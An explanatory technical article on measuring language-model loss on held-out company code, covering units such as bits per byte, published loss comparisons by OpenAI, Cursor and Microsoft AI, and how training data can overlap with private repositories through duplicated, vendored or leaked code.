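# Held-out production code as a validation set: checking for overlap with training data and reading the loss

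## What loss on held-out code measures

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Developers train one by having it predict large amounts of existing text, and they check its progress by measuring how well it predicts text they kept out of the training. For models that write software, that text is often source code, and quite often the developer's own. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the final loss of a series of models on the company's internal codebase. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) from Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, describes a similar measurement on the company's private code.

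The measurement produces one number, the *loss*, which developers use to compare models, choose training data and forecast how a larger training run will turn out. These uses assume that the model was not trained on the held-out code, which is hard to check when the training data contains trillions of tokens.

### The formula and its units

A tokenizer first cuts the text into *tokens*: words, parts of words or runs of punctuation, all from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model outputs a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token. To score a file, the developer runs the real file through the model, reads off the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, and adds up the negative logarithms:

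$$L = \sum_{n=1}^{N} -\log p(t_n \mid t_1, \dots, t_{n-1})$$

Here $t_1, \dots, t_N$ are the file's tokens and $L$ is its total loss, or negative log-likelihood (NLL), where lower is better. A token that the model gave probability 1 adds nothing to $L$. With base-2 logarithms, a token given probability 1/2 adds 1 bit, and a token given probability 1/1000 adds about 10 bits.

By the chain rule of probability, the product of the next-token probabilities is the probability that the model gives to the whole file, so the sum $L$ is minus the logarithm of that probability. Jurafsky and Martin (2025) point out in *Speech and Language Processing* that using logarithms also avoids multiplying so many small probabilities that the product becomes too small for a computer to store. *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) relies on another interpretation of $L$, based on compression. A lossless compressor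 can use a model's predictions, and $L$ in bits is the length of the compressed file under ideal coding.

Training software usually works with natural logarithms, which give the loss in *nats*. One bit is $\ln 2 \approx 0.693$ nats. Dividing the total by the number of tokens $N$ gives the average loss per token. *Perplexity* is 2 raised to the bits per token (or, equally, $e$ raised to the nats per token), and a perplexity of 2 means that the model was on average as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens. Dividing by the file's size in bytes, $B$, gives *bits per byte*:

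$$\text{bits per byte} = \frac{L_{\text{bits}}}{B} = \frac{N}{B} \times \frac{L_{\text{nats}}/N}{\ln 2}$$

Suppose a 12,000-byte file costs a model 3,000 bits in total. One tokenizer cuts the file into 4,000 tokens and another into 3,000.

| | 4,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per token | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Nats per token | 0.52 | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 1.68 | 2.00 |
| Bits per byte | 0.25 | 0.25 |

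The per-token figures make the second case look a third worse, although the file takes 3,000 bits to encode in both. The example is close to what current models achieve. Tan and colleagues collected newly published text in July 2026, and Gemma-4-31B, a Google model with downloadable weights, compressed the C++ files to 3.16% of their size, or 0.25 bits per byte. Python took 0.33 bits per byte and English fiction 0.73.

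The table assumes a fixed total of 3,000 bits, but in practice the tokenizer affects the total, so bits per byte describes a model and its tokenizer together. The measure is usually treated as directly comparable across tokenizers, for instance in *Objective vs. Search* (2026), because the byte count doesn't depend on the tokenizer. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (Schaeffer and Koyejo, 2026) examines untrained models that spread probability evenly over a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, so that the loss on every token is $\log V$. On English web text, bits per byte was lowest for a vocabulary of about 24,000, though no model had learned anything. Two published tokenizers with 200,000 entries each differed by 0.88 bits per byte. The gap must shrink with training, since a good model's entire loss is less than that.

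Developers have ways to avoid distortion from different tokenizers. *MAI-Thinking-1*, Microsoft AI's technical report on the model of that name, can compare losses directly because every model it evaluates uses the same tokenizer. Cursor summed the loss over its code without dividing by the number of tokens. This ranks models the same way as bits per byte, provided each model is scored on the same text.

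### Training, validation and test data

Jurafsky and Martin's textbook distinguishes three sets of text. Developers fit the model on the *training* set. They compare versions as they work on the *development* set, which most AI developers call the *validation* set. They save the *test* set for the end and evaluate the model on it once or a very few times.

Models are scored on unseen text because a model gives an artificially high probability to a sentence it was trained on. Jurafsky and Martin call this data contamination, and it lowers the loss without improving the model's ability to predict new text. They also warn that a team that tries every change on the same text, and keeps the changes that help, gradually tunes its model to that text without ever training on it. The same applies to private code. Microsoft AI trained several thousand small models on different mixtures of data and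 looked for the mixture that minimised a combined loss, in which its coding sets, including private Microsoft code, carried half the weight. The code was therefore validation data in the strict sense, and the final loss on it is likely to be a little lower than on fresh code, even if none of it was in the training data.

Training data can still contain copies of held-out text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) describes a validation set drawn from a separate portion of a web dataset. Even though the validation and training portions had no web addresses in common, they shared 45 documents with identical text, about 0.8% of the validation set. Most were boilerplate pages. Newly published text can have a similar problem, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge, because a model may have been trained on earlier copies of it.

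### Why developers like loss

Measuring loss on a file takes little compute because it is the same computation as training on the file, without the update. The model doesn't have to generate an answer, and no second model has to judge one. Loss also needs no answer key, because the next token in the file is the answer. According to Microsoft AI, domain experts need several rounds of writing, calibration and checking to produce a question-and-answer test, whereas any text on the right topic can serve as a first loss evaluation.

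OpenAI chose loss because it usually changes more smoothly than other measures as training runs get larger, which makes it possible to fit a scaling law (a formula that predicts loss from compute). Part of the smoothness comes from the scoring procedure. At each step the model sees the true preceding text rather than its own output, so one bad guess does not affect later predictions. Benchmarks that ask for a finished answer are more sensitive to details such as formatting. Microsoft AI gives the example of MBPP, a set of Python exercises whose shared prompt uses Unix line endings while the problem statements use Windows ones. Models handle this inconsistency differently depending on the formatting of their training data.

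It is less clear whether models with lower loss are better at programming. Across 80 models, Tan and colleagues found that those with a lower compression rate on scientific papers and code tended to score higher on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test (rank correlation −0.88). Cursor gave a smaller model three different amounts of extra training on code, followed by identical reinforcement learning, and the versions with lower loss earned higher reward. However, Schaeffer and Koyejo found weaker correlations when they compared models of one network design trained with 85 different tokenizers. The correlation between bits per byte and score was only −0.28 on the HumanEval programming problems and −0.22 on MBPP, and the uncertainty interval for MBPP included zero.

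These findings are compatible. Tan's models range from about half a billion to 36 billion parameters, and the larger ones do better on both prediction and tests, whereas the 85 models are similar to one another. Loss seems good at telling strong models from weak ones and poor at ranking models that differ mainly in their tokenizer. Schaeffer and Koyejo give one reason that matters a good deal for code, which is that many different programs pass the same tests, but the loss counts only the probability of the exact program in the file. If a company's engineers write `cfg` where most of the world writes `config`, the model's loss goes up even if it understands the program perfectly.

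In *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026), which followed a code model through 20 checkpoints, loss on purpose-built validation sets tracked task performance better than loss on a slice held out from the training data. The correlations between loss on the held-out slice and the task measures were between 0.25 and 0.54.

### Production code and private code

Jurafsky and Martin advise choosing test text that resembles the text the model will be used on. For a coding assistant, much of that text is internal company code, which is one argument for scoring models on it.

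*Production code* runs a live product or service, unlike prototypes, exercises and throwaway scripts. *Private code* is source code that an organisation keeps inside. People often confuse the two, but the Linux kernel is production code that anyone can read, and a private repository will normally contain experiments that never reach a customer. Cursor calls its private monorepo (one repository holding many of a company's projects) an "uncontaminated source", meaning that its code was not in the training data of the three open models Cursor was choosing between. Supporting that claim takes evidence beyond the fact that the repository is private.

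### Exact, near and semantic duplicates

A copy in the training data may differ from the validation code, and how much it differs decides whether anyone will find it. Here is a three-line Python function that computes an average:

```python
def mean(values):
    total = sum(values)
    return total / len(values)
```

An *exact duplicate* is identical byte for byte, or identical after a stated normalisation. This version matches the original once a program strips out all whitespace:

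```python
def mean( values ):
  total = sum( values )
  return total / len( values )
```

A *near duplicate* is a copy with small edits:

```python
def average(values):
    total = sum(values)
    return total / len(values)
```

The usual way to find near duplicates is to compute the *Jaccard similarity* of two files, the number of fragments they share divided by the number that occur in either. Here, a fragment is any run of three consecutive names or symbols, ignoring layout. The original function has 15 distinct runs. Changing `mean` to `average` alters two of them, so the two versions share 13 runs out of 17, a similarity of 0.76. Renaming `total` as well lowers the similarity to 7 out of 23, or 0.30.

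Microsoft AI removes fuzzy duplicates at a threshold of 0.8. With fragments cut this way, a filter at that threshold would miss even the copy with one renamed function. In a file of several hundred lines, one renamed function would barely lower the similarity score, so the problem mostly affects short files and code with systematic renaming.

A *semantic duplicate* does the same thing in different text:

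```python
def centre(xs):
    n = len(xs)
    return sum(x / n for x in xs)
```

This function shares no three-symbol run with the original, so their Jaccard similarity is zero. It returns the same average for any non-empty list of numbers, apart from rounding. Given an empty list, it returns 0, while the original stops with an error. Whether the two are duplicates depends on how strict one wants to be, and research on copied code has not settled the question.

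That research calls duplicated code *clones*. *A Survey on the Evaluation of Clone Detection Performance and Benchmarking* (2020) describes four types. Type 1 clones differ only in layout and comments. Type 2 clones can also differ in names and literal values, and Type 3 clones can differ in whole statements as well. Type 4 clones implement the same or similar functionality in dissimilar text. Exact duplicates correspond roughly to Type 1, near duplicates to Types 2 and 3, and semantic duplicates to Type 4. The survey treats the first two types as well defined and the last two as fuzzy. *Detecting Essence Code Clones via Information Theoretic Analysis* (2025) repeats a common convention that puts the border between Types 3 and 4 at a similarity of 0.5.

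Better measurement cannot completely remove the fuzziness in identifying semantic duplicates. *How the Misuse of a Dataset Harmed Semantic Clone Detection* (2025) invokes Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, which implies that no procedure can decide for every pair of programs whether they behave identically. In practice, developers approximate. Microsoft AI uses an embedding model to turn each document into a list of numbers, with similar documents close together, and keeps only a few documents from each cluster. Semantic duplicates can also arise without copying. Microsoft AI observes that people working independently often write nearly the same solution to a well-known exercise, such as walking through a binary search tree.

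### Membership and resemblance

*Membership* and *resemblance* are easy to confuse in validation code. Membership is whether the code, or a copy of it, was in the training data. For exact copies, the answer is yes or no for each file, even if nobody outside the developer can look it up. Resemblance is how similar the code is to the training data in its programming language, libraries, naming and coding habits. It varies by degree and is never zero for code in any widely used language.

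Loss on held-out code can fall because the training data contains more code of the same general kind, even if it contains none of the validation files. Microsoft AI trained 183 models at three sizes on 61 mixtures of web pages, code and other text. At each size, past a certain point, a mixture could lower the loss on validation code only by raising it on validation web pages.

A model could have a very low loss on a company's payment service, written in a popular web framework, even if the service was wholly absent from the training data. Its loss could be several times higher on a tool written in the company's in-house language that was also absent. A low loss on the payment service would therefore not be a sign of a leak, and proving that nothing leaked would not show how well the model predicts the in-house language.

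## Company reports of loss on their own code

OpenAI, Cursor and Microsoft AI have each published losses on source code from their own repositories. All three say the models had not seen the code, but they give different amounts of evidence. Two of them also scored models from other developers, whose training data they could not inspect.

### OpenAI's internal codebase (2023)

A training run the size of GPT-4's costs too much to repeat with different settings, so OpenAI wanted to learn from small runs how the large one would turn out. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, the company forecast the model's final loss on code from its internal codebase. It took smaller models trained by the same method with at most 10,000 times less compute (the amount of arithmetic spent on training) and fitted a scaling law to their losses:

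$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here $C$ is the compute and $L(C)$ is the final loss. The exponent $b$ is negative, so the term $aC^b$ shrinks as compute grows. The constant $c$ is the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute removes. OpenAI's chart sets GPT-4's compute to 1, so $a$ is GPT-4's predicted loss minus $c$.

OpenAI did not publish the three fitted values. With the invented values $a = 0.2$, $b = -0.1$ and $c = 1$, the formula gives:

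| Compute, relative to the full run | Loss |
|---|---|
| 1/100,000,000 | 2.26 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 1.80 |
| 1/10,000 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.20 |

Each hundredfold increase in compute cuts the part of the loss above $c$ by 37%. A plain power law without $c$, fitted to the two largest of the small runs, would forecast a loss of 1.05 for the full run instead of 1.20. So the forecast depends a lot on $c$, which nobody can observe directly. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) estimates such a floor for recently published text at 0.317 nats per byte. DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base reached the lowest loss of any model on that text, 0.334, so the floor can't be higher than that.

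The floor depends on the training data too. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) defines it as the lowest loss on one dataset that a model of unlimited size could reach after unlimited training on another. If the training dataset contained copies of the validation code, the floor would fall. OpenAI's accurate forecast is therefore poor evidence that its code was unseen. The small models and GPT-4 shared a methodology, and if the validation code had leaked into the training data for all of them, the leak might have lowered the whole curve without making the fit worse.

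OpenAI says it chose this code because it was a "convenient, large dataset of code tokens" that the training set did not contain. Loss was easier to forecast than test scores. When the company forecast GPT-4's pass rate on HumanEval, it set aside the 15 hardest problems, because very low pass rates are difficult to estimate from small models, and sorted the rest into six levels of difficulty. GPT-4 still did worse than forecast on the easiest level.

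OpenAI calls its loss forecast highly accurate but doesn't report the forecast's error. Its chart shows GPT-4 at roughly 1.2 bits per word, but the company doesn't explain what counts as a word in source code, so outside readers can't convert the figure to bits per byte.

OpenAI's only statement about overlap is that the codebase was not part of the training set. It withheld all details of how it built that set, for competitive and safety reasons. For published benchmarks, it searched the training data for test questions, found that parts of BIG-bench had been included by accident, and dropped that benchmark from its results. It describes no such search for the codebase. OpenAI owned the code and assembled the training data, so it was in a good position to know whether they overlapped. But leaving out its own repositories would not have removed public copies of any open-source code inside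 them.

### Cursor's monorepo (March 2026)

Cursor built its coding agent Composer 2 on top of another developer's model, and used its own code to help choose which one. The candidates, all with downloadable weights, were DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and GLM-5 from Zhipu AI, also Chinese. They took three tests:

| Model | Coding knowledge (higher is better) | State-tracking error (lower is better) | Total loss on the monorepo (lower is better) |
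|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 68.9% | 66 | 11.75 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | 83.2% | 86 | 13.81 million |
| GLM-5 | 79.2% | 92 | 14.11 million |

The knowledge questions came from occasions when an earlier Composer model had to read a library's source code or search the web. In the state-tracking test, also built from the monorepo, a model must reproduce a file after a long series of edits. The error is the average distance in characters from the right answer.

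Cursor computed the loss by joining the monorepo's files in alphabetical order and summing the negative log-likelihoods over a rolling window. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so the window moves along the joined files, and the model predicts each token from the earlier tokens in the window. Alphabetical order probably puts files from the same folder next to each other, which lets a model use names from neighbouring files.

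How much this helps depends on the length of the window, which Cursor does not give. Tan and colleagues measured the effect of context on scientific papers. Three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters had compression rates 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points better between 16 and 32 kilobytes into a document than in its second kilobyte. RWKV7-G1J-7.2B was ahead of Qwen3-8B by 0.07 points early in the documents but behind by 0.37 points later on. A different window could therefore have produced a different ranking, at least among models that were close.

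Cursor's totals are also hard to compare with anyone else's, because Cursor gives neither the size of the monorepo nor the unit of the loss. If Cursor's code is about as predictable for DeepSeek V3.2 as Microsoft's training framework, on which that model scored 0.2505 bits per byte, the size can be roughly estimated from the totals. The monorepo would be about 47 megabytes if they are in bits and 68 megabytes if they are in nats. Either size is large enough that luck in the choice of files is unlikely to explain why Kimi's total is 18% higher than DeepSeek's.

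Cursor chose Kimi K2.5 even though DeepSeek had the lowest loss and the smallest state-tracking error. Kimi had the best knowledge score by four points, and Cursor cites the model's strong general performance and its efficiency on Cursor's infrastructure. Cursor deliberately ignored benchmarks for coding agents because reinforcement learning changes those scores so much.

Cursor's choice of Kimi K2.5 over DeepSeek V3.2 may seem at odds with its finding that lower loss went with higher reward in later reinforcement learning. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush presents this as cause and effect, saying that reducing the pretraining loss improves later reinforcement learning. But the experiment had only three data points, all from versions of Qwen3-Coder-30B, a model with about 30 billion parameters. Cursor measured each version's loss after fine-tuning it on a small dataset, and its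 reward after a fixed number of reinforcement-learning steps. The results support using loss to decide how much more to train a given model, but they are weak evidence about whether DeepSeek V3.2 would have made a better agent than Kimi K2.5. Composer 2 scored 61.3% on Cursor's own benchmark, against 36.0% for the original Kimi K2.5, but Cursor reports no version built on DeepSeek.

Cursor's only evidence that the three base models hadn't seen the monorepo is that the repository is private. After choosing Kimi K2.5, Cursor trained it on a large mix of data, most of it code, and the loss on the company's internal codebase fell steadily throughout the run. Cursor controlled the training data at this stage, but it doesn't list what the mix contained or explain how it kept the monorepo out. It presumably did exclude the code, since it calls the measurement an evaluation loss. If some had slipped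 in, part of the fall would be due to memorisation.

*Introducing Composer 2.5*, Cursor's announcement of its next model, does not report a loss on the codebase. Composer 2.5 starts from the same Kimi checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights). According to the announcement, Cursor and SpaceXAI are also training a much larger model from scratch, so any claim that the codebase is uncontaminated for that model will depend entirely on the two companies' own filtering.

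### Microsoft AI's loss suite and training framework (June 2026)

Microsoft AI has a suite of nearly 40 loss tests, grouped into coding, STEM, mathematics, general knowledge and multilingual text. The coding group includes code and pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) from private Microsoft projects, and records of people coding with earlier models. The company normalises each loss against a fixed reference model before averaging within a group, so that a test with large raw losses doesn't dominate the average.

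It also fits a scaling law of the same form as OpenAI's, written $L = AC^{-\alpha} + E$, and runs it backwards to convert losses into compute. Microsoft AI first fits the curve $f$ to a baseline family of models. If a new design reaches a loss $L'$ at cost $C'$, the curve gives the cost at which the baseline would have reached the same loss. The ratio of the two costs is the *efficiency gain*:

$$\text{EG} = \frac{f^{-1}(L')}{C'}$$

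An efficiency gain of 1.3 means that the baseline would need 30% more compute to match the new design. Near the floor the curve is almost flat, so a tiny change in loss corresponds to a lot of compute. On the invented curve above, a design that lowered the loss by less than 1%, from 1.20 to 1.19, with the compute of the full run would have an efficiency gain of $(0.2/0.19)^{10}$, or about 1.67. So even a small overlap is a concern, because a new data source containing copies of a few validation files could look like a major improvement.

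Microsoft AI published bits per byte for six models on four held-out tests, but not its models' losses on the private projects. One test is based on the source code of YOLO, the company's in-house framework for training large models, and the other three came from outside vendors. Microsoft AI made MAI-Thinking-1 from the base model MAI-Base-1. Most of the six are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, so the table gives both the total number of parameters and the number used per token.

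| Model | Active / total parameters (billions) | YOLO code | Question answering | STEM | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 / 31 | 0.2594 | 0.4627 | 0.4386 | 0.4280 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37 / 685 | 0.2505 | 0.4549 | 0.4149 | 0.4075 |
| Earlier Microsoft AI model | 23 / 612 | 0.2483 | 0.4511 | 0.4133 | 0.3937 |
| Kimi K2 | 32 / 1,000 | 0.2478 | 0.4459 | 0.4038 | 0.3853 |
| MAI-Base-1 | 35 / 1,000 | 0.2441 | 0.4421 | 0.3978 | 0.3844 |
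| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 / 1,600 | 0.2401 | 0.4344 | 0.3939 | 0.3788 |

Microsoft AI is confident that none of the models had trained on any of the four tests, because YOLO is internal code and the vendors wrote the rest to order. It left its multilingual tests out of the comparison because they come from public sources. It had removed those sources from its own training data but could not know whether other developers had done the same. Microsoft AI reports that it took its own models' training code from public GitHub repositories, up to June 2025, and deduplicated all its loss tests against the training data.

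YOLO is not entirely new code, however. Its system for saving checkpoints builds on a public PyTorch library. Microsoft AI rewrote much of that library but kept its public interfaces and the core logic that maps pieces of the model to storage. It is unclear whether the tested files include this code or YOLO merely imports it. If they include it, any of the six models may have trained on the original. The company also drew on its experience with three other public training frameworks, Megatron-Core, DeepSpeed and TorchTitan, which would make YOLO resemble public code without copying it. Both effects should lower every model's loss somewhat, so they matter more for the absolute figures than for the ranking.

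The table allows a crude check for whether YOLO leaked into Microsoft AI's own training data. If MAI-Base-1 had trained on a large part of YOLO, it should do unusually well there compared with the tests that outsiders wrote, but it doesn't. The six models rank in the same order in all four columns. MAI-Base-1 beats Kimi K2 by 1.5% on both YOLO and STEM, and by less on the other two tests. It trails DeepSeek V4 Pro by 1.7% on YOLO and by 1.0% to 1.8% on the other tests. A leak of a few files would be too small to show up in this comparison.

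A model with a lower loss on YOLO does not necessarily do better on every programming test. In DeepSeek's model card for V4, the base version of V4 Pro scored higher than the base version of V3.2 on HumanEval (76.8% against 62.8%) but lower on BigCodeBench, another set of programming tasks (59.2% against 63.9%).

### Opposite rankings on two private codebases

Cursor and Microsoft AI both compared DeepSeek V3.2 with a Kimi model, with opposite results. Kimi's loss was 18% higher than DeepSeek's on Cursor's code and 1% lower on Microsoft AI's. The companies probably did not test the same models, so the difference does not establish that DeepSeek had seen some of Cursor's code or that the two codebases test different skills.

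Microsoft AI used Kimi-K2-Base and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-Base. Both are base models, which have been pretrained but have not had the later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that produce an assistant or agent. Cursor used Kimi K2.5. According to Microsoft's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a page in the company's model catalogue, Moonshot made it by continuing to pretrain Kimi-K2-Base on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. The European Open Source AI Index's *Kimi K2.5* entry lists weights for the finished model but none for a base version. Cursor describes its starting point as an open-source checkpoint, so it most likely measured the finished, post-trained model. Cursor also used DeepSeek V3.2 but does not specify which version.

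Post-training rewards a model for useful answers and successful actions, and it tends to make the model worse at predicting raw files. Kimi K2.5 had 15 trillion more tokens of pretraining than Kimi K2 and ought to predict code at least as well, so post-training is a plausible reason for its poor result. If Cursor compared a post-trained Kimi with a base DeepSeek, the gap could be mostly an artefact of post-training. If both were post-trained, the result would depend on how much each developer's post-training had worsened its model's predictions.

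It is also unclear which version of DeepSeek V4 Pro got the best score in Microsoft AI's table. The company says it compared base models, but its footnote for DeepSeek V4 Pro names the post-trained release, which DeepSeek distributes separately from the base version. Unless the footnote is a mistake, the base version would probably have a loss even lower than the reported 0.2401. The ranking at the top is plausible either way, since *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* also gives DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base a lower loss than Kimi-K2-Base on recently published text.

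Programming language could also contribute. YOLO is built on PyTorch and includes specialised code for graphics processors, while the one source file that Cursor shows from its own engineers' tasks is in TypeScript. In Tan and colleagues' results, ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B compressed new C++ files 2% better than Alibaba's Qwen3.5-35B but did 4% worse on JavaScript and 1% worse on Python. Reversals of this size between models of similar strength need no special explanation. Kimi's 1% lead on YOLO is similarly small, and the tokenizer effects that Schaeffer and Koyejo describe can also matter at that size.

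An 18% gap is much larger than any of these language effects, so the most likely cause seems to be a difference in checkpoints or measurement procedure. A leak of Cursor's code to DeepSeek is possible, but the reversal is hardly evidence for it. Cursor and Microsoft AI could answer much of the question by scoring the same downloadable base models on both codebases with the same window.

### Other measurements on proprietary code

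*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) uses a proprietary validation set drawn from high-quality internal repositories. Copyright headers and other metadata were removed from the set, a step that the three companies don't describe. These lines recur in so many files that a model can predict them almost perfectly, so leaving them in lowers the loss for reasons that have little to do with programming ability.

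The study's researchers required that no validation sample be in the training data of any model, but they could enforce this only for models they trained themselves. They also built a public set from GitHub repositories created between May and November 2024, after the training cutoff of existing code models. Earlier copies of this code may still exist, since someone can create a repository in June 2024 and fill it with a library that has been public for ten years.

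*CIDR* (2026), which presents a dataset of industrial source code, describes its procedure more explicitly. It keeps 52 whole repositories (13,827 files) out of training and measures perplexity on them in 1,024-token windows, before and after adapting a model to industrial code. On PHP, perplexity fell from 2.122 to 2.010. This is a 5.3% drop in perplexity but a 7.2% drop in bits per token (from 1.09 to 1.01), so percentage changes from different reports are comparable only when they use the same unit.

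The gain in prediction barely carried over to code completion. The model had to fill in one missing line in each of 300 PHP files, and it got 139 exactly right before the adaptation and 136 after. When it had to write the next line instead, it got 100 exactly right before and 106 after. Differences this small could easily be chance.

Comparing one model's loss before and after adaptation is less sensitive to overlap with the original training data than comparing models from different companies. If the original model had already seen some of the held-out code, both losses would be lower, and the change between them would still come mainly from the adaptation. The comparison does not correct for code that the held-out repositories share with the ones used for adaptation, such as a library that several projects have copied.

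## Surveys of copied code, public and private

Public code contains many libraries that several projects have copied, like the ones that complicate the CIDR comparison. They matter for validation because a private repository can contain a lot of public text.

Researchers began counting copies because copies distort other research on software. The best-known survey is *DéjàVu* (2017), by Crista Lopes of the University of California, Irvine, and colleagues. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, counted copies in datasets that researchers use to train models and ran training experiments. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2025), in *The Heap*, counted copies while collecting code for testing language models. Two more counts come from Hugging Face's documentation of The Stack, a series of open datasets of GitHub code for training models,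 with *the stack dedup* covering version 1 and *The Stack v3* covering the 2026 version.

| Count | Sample | What counts as a copy | Share of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DéjàVu* | 428 million Java, C/C++, Python and JavaScript files from 4.5 million GitHub projects, without forks | Identical file | 80% |
| Allamanis | Ten research datasets | Most names and literal values in common | 4.7% to 68.7% |
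| The Stack v1 | 51.76 billion files of all kinds from public GitHub repositories | Identical file | 90% |
| The Stack v3 | 113.7 terabytes of code | Estimated Jaccard similarity of at least 0.7, counted after identical files are merged | 13% of the bytes |
| The Heap | 97 million files from 733,663 repositories | Identical once comments and whitespace are gone | 66% |

### Why the rates differ so much

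The 80% in the first row is the share of duplicates implied by the survey's totals, which count 85 million distinct files out of 428 million. Later papers, including *On Inter-dataset Code Duplication and Data Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024), usually repeat the survey's headline figure of 70%, which doesn't match those totals.

Most of the copies are JavaScript. Only 6% of the 262 million JavaScript files were distinct, compared with 60% of the 73 million Java files. JavaScript developers often uploaded `node_modules`, the folder where the npm package manager puts a project's libraries, so the same library file appears in thousands of projects. Without JavaScript, the share of copies falls to a little under 60%. The survey also excludes forks, which are copies of whole repositories made with GitHub's fork button. Developers copy repositories in other ways too, and *A Dataset for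 GitHub Repository Deduplication* (2020) lists 10.6 million GitHub projects that are copies of others.

Duplication also varied by language in The Heap, where about 70% of Python files were distinct, but only 19% of C files and 2% of R files.

Near duplicates are harder to count. Lopes calculated in *The Curious Case of Code Duplication in GitHub* that comparing every pair of JavaScript files would take almost 22 million years at 10 milliseconds a pair. All large surveys of near duplicates therefore take shortcuts. Lopes's team reduced each file to counts of its tokens, ignoring their order.

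Allamanis adapted the same method. He counted two files as duplicates if their sets of names and literal values had a Jaccard similarity above 0.8, and above 0.7 when repeats counted separately. He ignored files with fewer than 20 such tokens. He inspected 200 of the pairs by hand, and all were real duplicates. The creators of the ten datasets had already tried to remove exact copies, so his figures cover only the duplicates that remained. The highest figure, 68.7%, comes from a dataset that stores each Java method separately, and short methods resemble each other more often than whole files do.

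Shortcuts for finding near-duplicates can overstate how common they are. In *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2*, Lozhkov, Li and colleagues (2024) grouped files with a similarity of about 0.7 and kept one from each group. By Hugging Face's figures, this cut the dataset from 67.5 to 32.1 terabytes, a loss of 52%. Version 3 used the same threshold and lost 13%. Part of the difference came from a bug that made version 2 discard more files than intended, according to *Fresh Data for Coding Models*, a deeplearning.ai article. Version 3 also checks the estimated similarity of each proposed pair before grouping the files, which version 2 did not. It would have been reasonable to infer a near-duplicate rate of about half from The Stack v2, but that rate was much too high.

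### What the rates imply for a private repository

None of these samples contains private code. A duplication rate is the share of files that would be removed if only one copy of each were kept. A developer checking a validation set needs a slightly different number, the share of its files that have a copy in the training data.

Allamanis also measured duplication between the training and test files of a large Java dataset. With a random split by file, 24.1% of the test files had a duplicate in the training set. With whole projects assigned to one side or the other, 8.9% did. Holding out a company's repository is more like holding out a whole project, so 8.9% is a better starting guess than 80%. But it comes from public Java projects in one research dataset, and a company's copying habits may be quite different.

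The amount of copied code also varies too much between projects for an average to predict it for any one of them. In *DéjàVu*, 9% to 31% of projects, depending on the language, had copies of at least 80% of their files elsewhere on GitHub, while many others must have been mostly original. The surveys give a developer good reason not to assume that overlap is zero, but they can't show that Cursor's monorepo or Microsoft AI's YOLO contains even one copied file.

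### How public text gets into private code

The most obvious source of overlap is *vendoring*, where engineers copy a library into the repository. Popescu (2025), in *Dataset Development for LLMs4Code*, a master's thesis from Delft University of Technology, reviews several surveys of copying between Java projects. In one, Ossher and colleagues examined more than 13,000 projects and identified over 10% of the files as copies. Most of the examples they checked by hand were widely used third-party libraries or Java extension classes. Gharehyazie and colleagues found that most copied code comes from elsewhere in the same project, followed by projects in the same field. Copying within a private repository creates no overlap with training data, but copying from public projects in the same field does.

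A company can check its validation code for vendored files fairly easily with go-enry, the open-source tool Hugging Face used to label vendored and generated files in The Stack v3. Reporting the loss with and without the flagged files would show how much those files affect it, although Hugging Face warns that the flag for generated files may be unreliable.

Generated files are a separate problem, because two companies that run the same generator on similar inputs get similar text without either copying from the other. Allamanis found that the near duplicates in one C# dataset were mostly generated files. Hugging Face drops files from its training set if their first five lines contain a marker showing they were automatically generated. Developers who build their own training data may not apply this filter, and some generators leave no marker.

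Pasted snippets seem to matter less. *Stack Overflow in Github* (2017) compares 290 million function definitions from public Python repositories with 1.9 million snippets from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. Exact matches were under 1%. About 405,000 distinct blocks on GitHub closely resembled a snippet, or roughly one for every 700 function definitions. Some code was copied from well-known projects such as Django to Stack Overflow. The ten most duplicated blocks on GitHub were all two lines long, so many matches are too short to mean much.

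Coding assistants are a newer way for public code to enter private repositories, since a model can reproduce code it has memorised and the result looks like an engineer's own work. Popescu cites a study in which about 57% of 20,000 outputs from CodeParrot, an early open code model, contained memorised text. A repository with a lot of AI-written code may also have a low loss without any copying, because text from one model is probably easy for similar models to predict.

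### How private code gets out

Companies often publish internal projects. If a company keeps using a library after publishing it, its private repository and GitHub hold the same files. Meta published React, its library for building web interfaces, in 2013 and kept using it internally.

Repositories can also be public for a while and then disappear. The Stack v1 started with 220.92 million repository names from GitHub's public event records for 2015 to March 2022. Only 137.36 million of those repositories were still accessible during the download, between November 2021 and June 2022. Hugging Face says the owners had deleted the other 38%. Anyone who crawled GitHub earlier could have kept copies, so a repository that is private today may still be in somebody's training data.

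Leaks are the most worrying case, and the evidence on them is thin. *An Exploratory Investigation into Code License Infringements* (Katzy, Popescu and colleagues, 2024) found a file in RedPajama, an open training dataset, whose opening comment describes it as a company's proprietary and confidential information. Across six datasets, the researchers found about 11 million opening comments that restricted copying without naming a standard copyleft licence. These comments don't prove that anyone leaked the files. Companies sometimes publish code and forget to remove the old header, and the search terms included "following conditions are met", a phrase that also appears in permissive licences. The confidential header does show that private-looking files can get through the filters.

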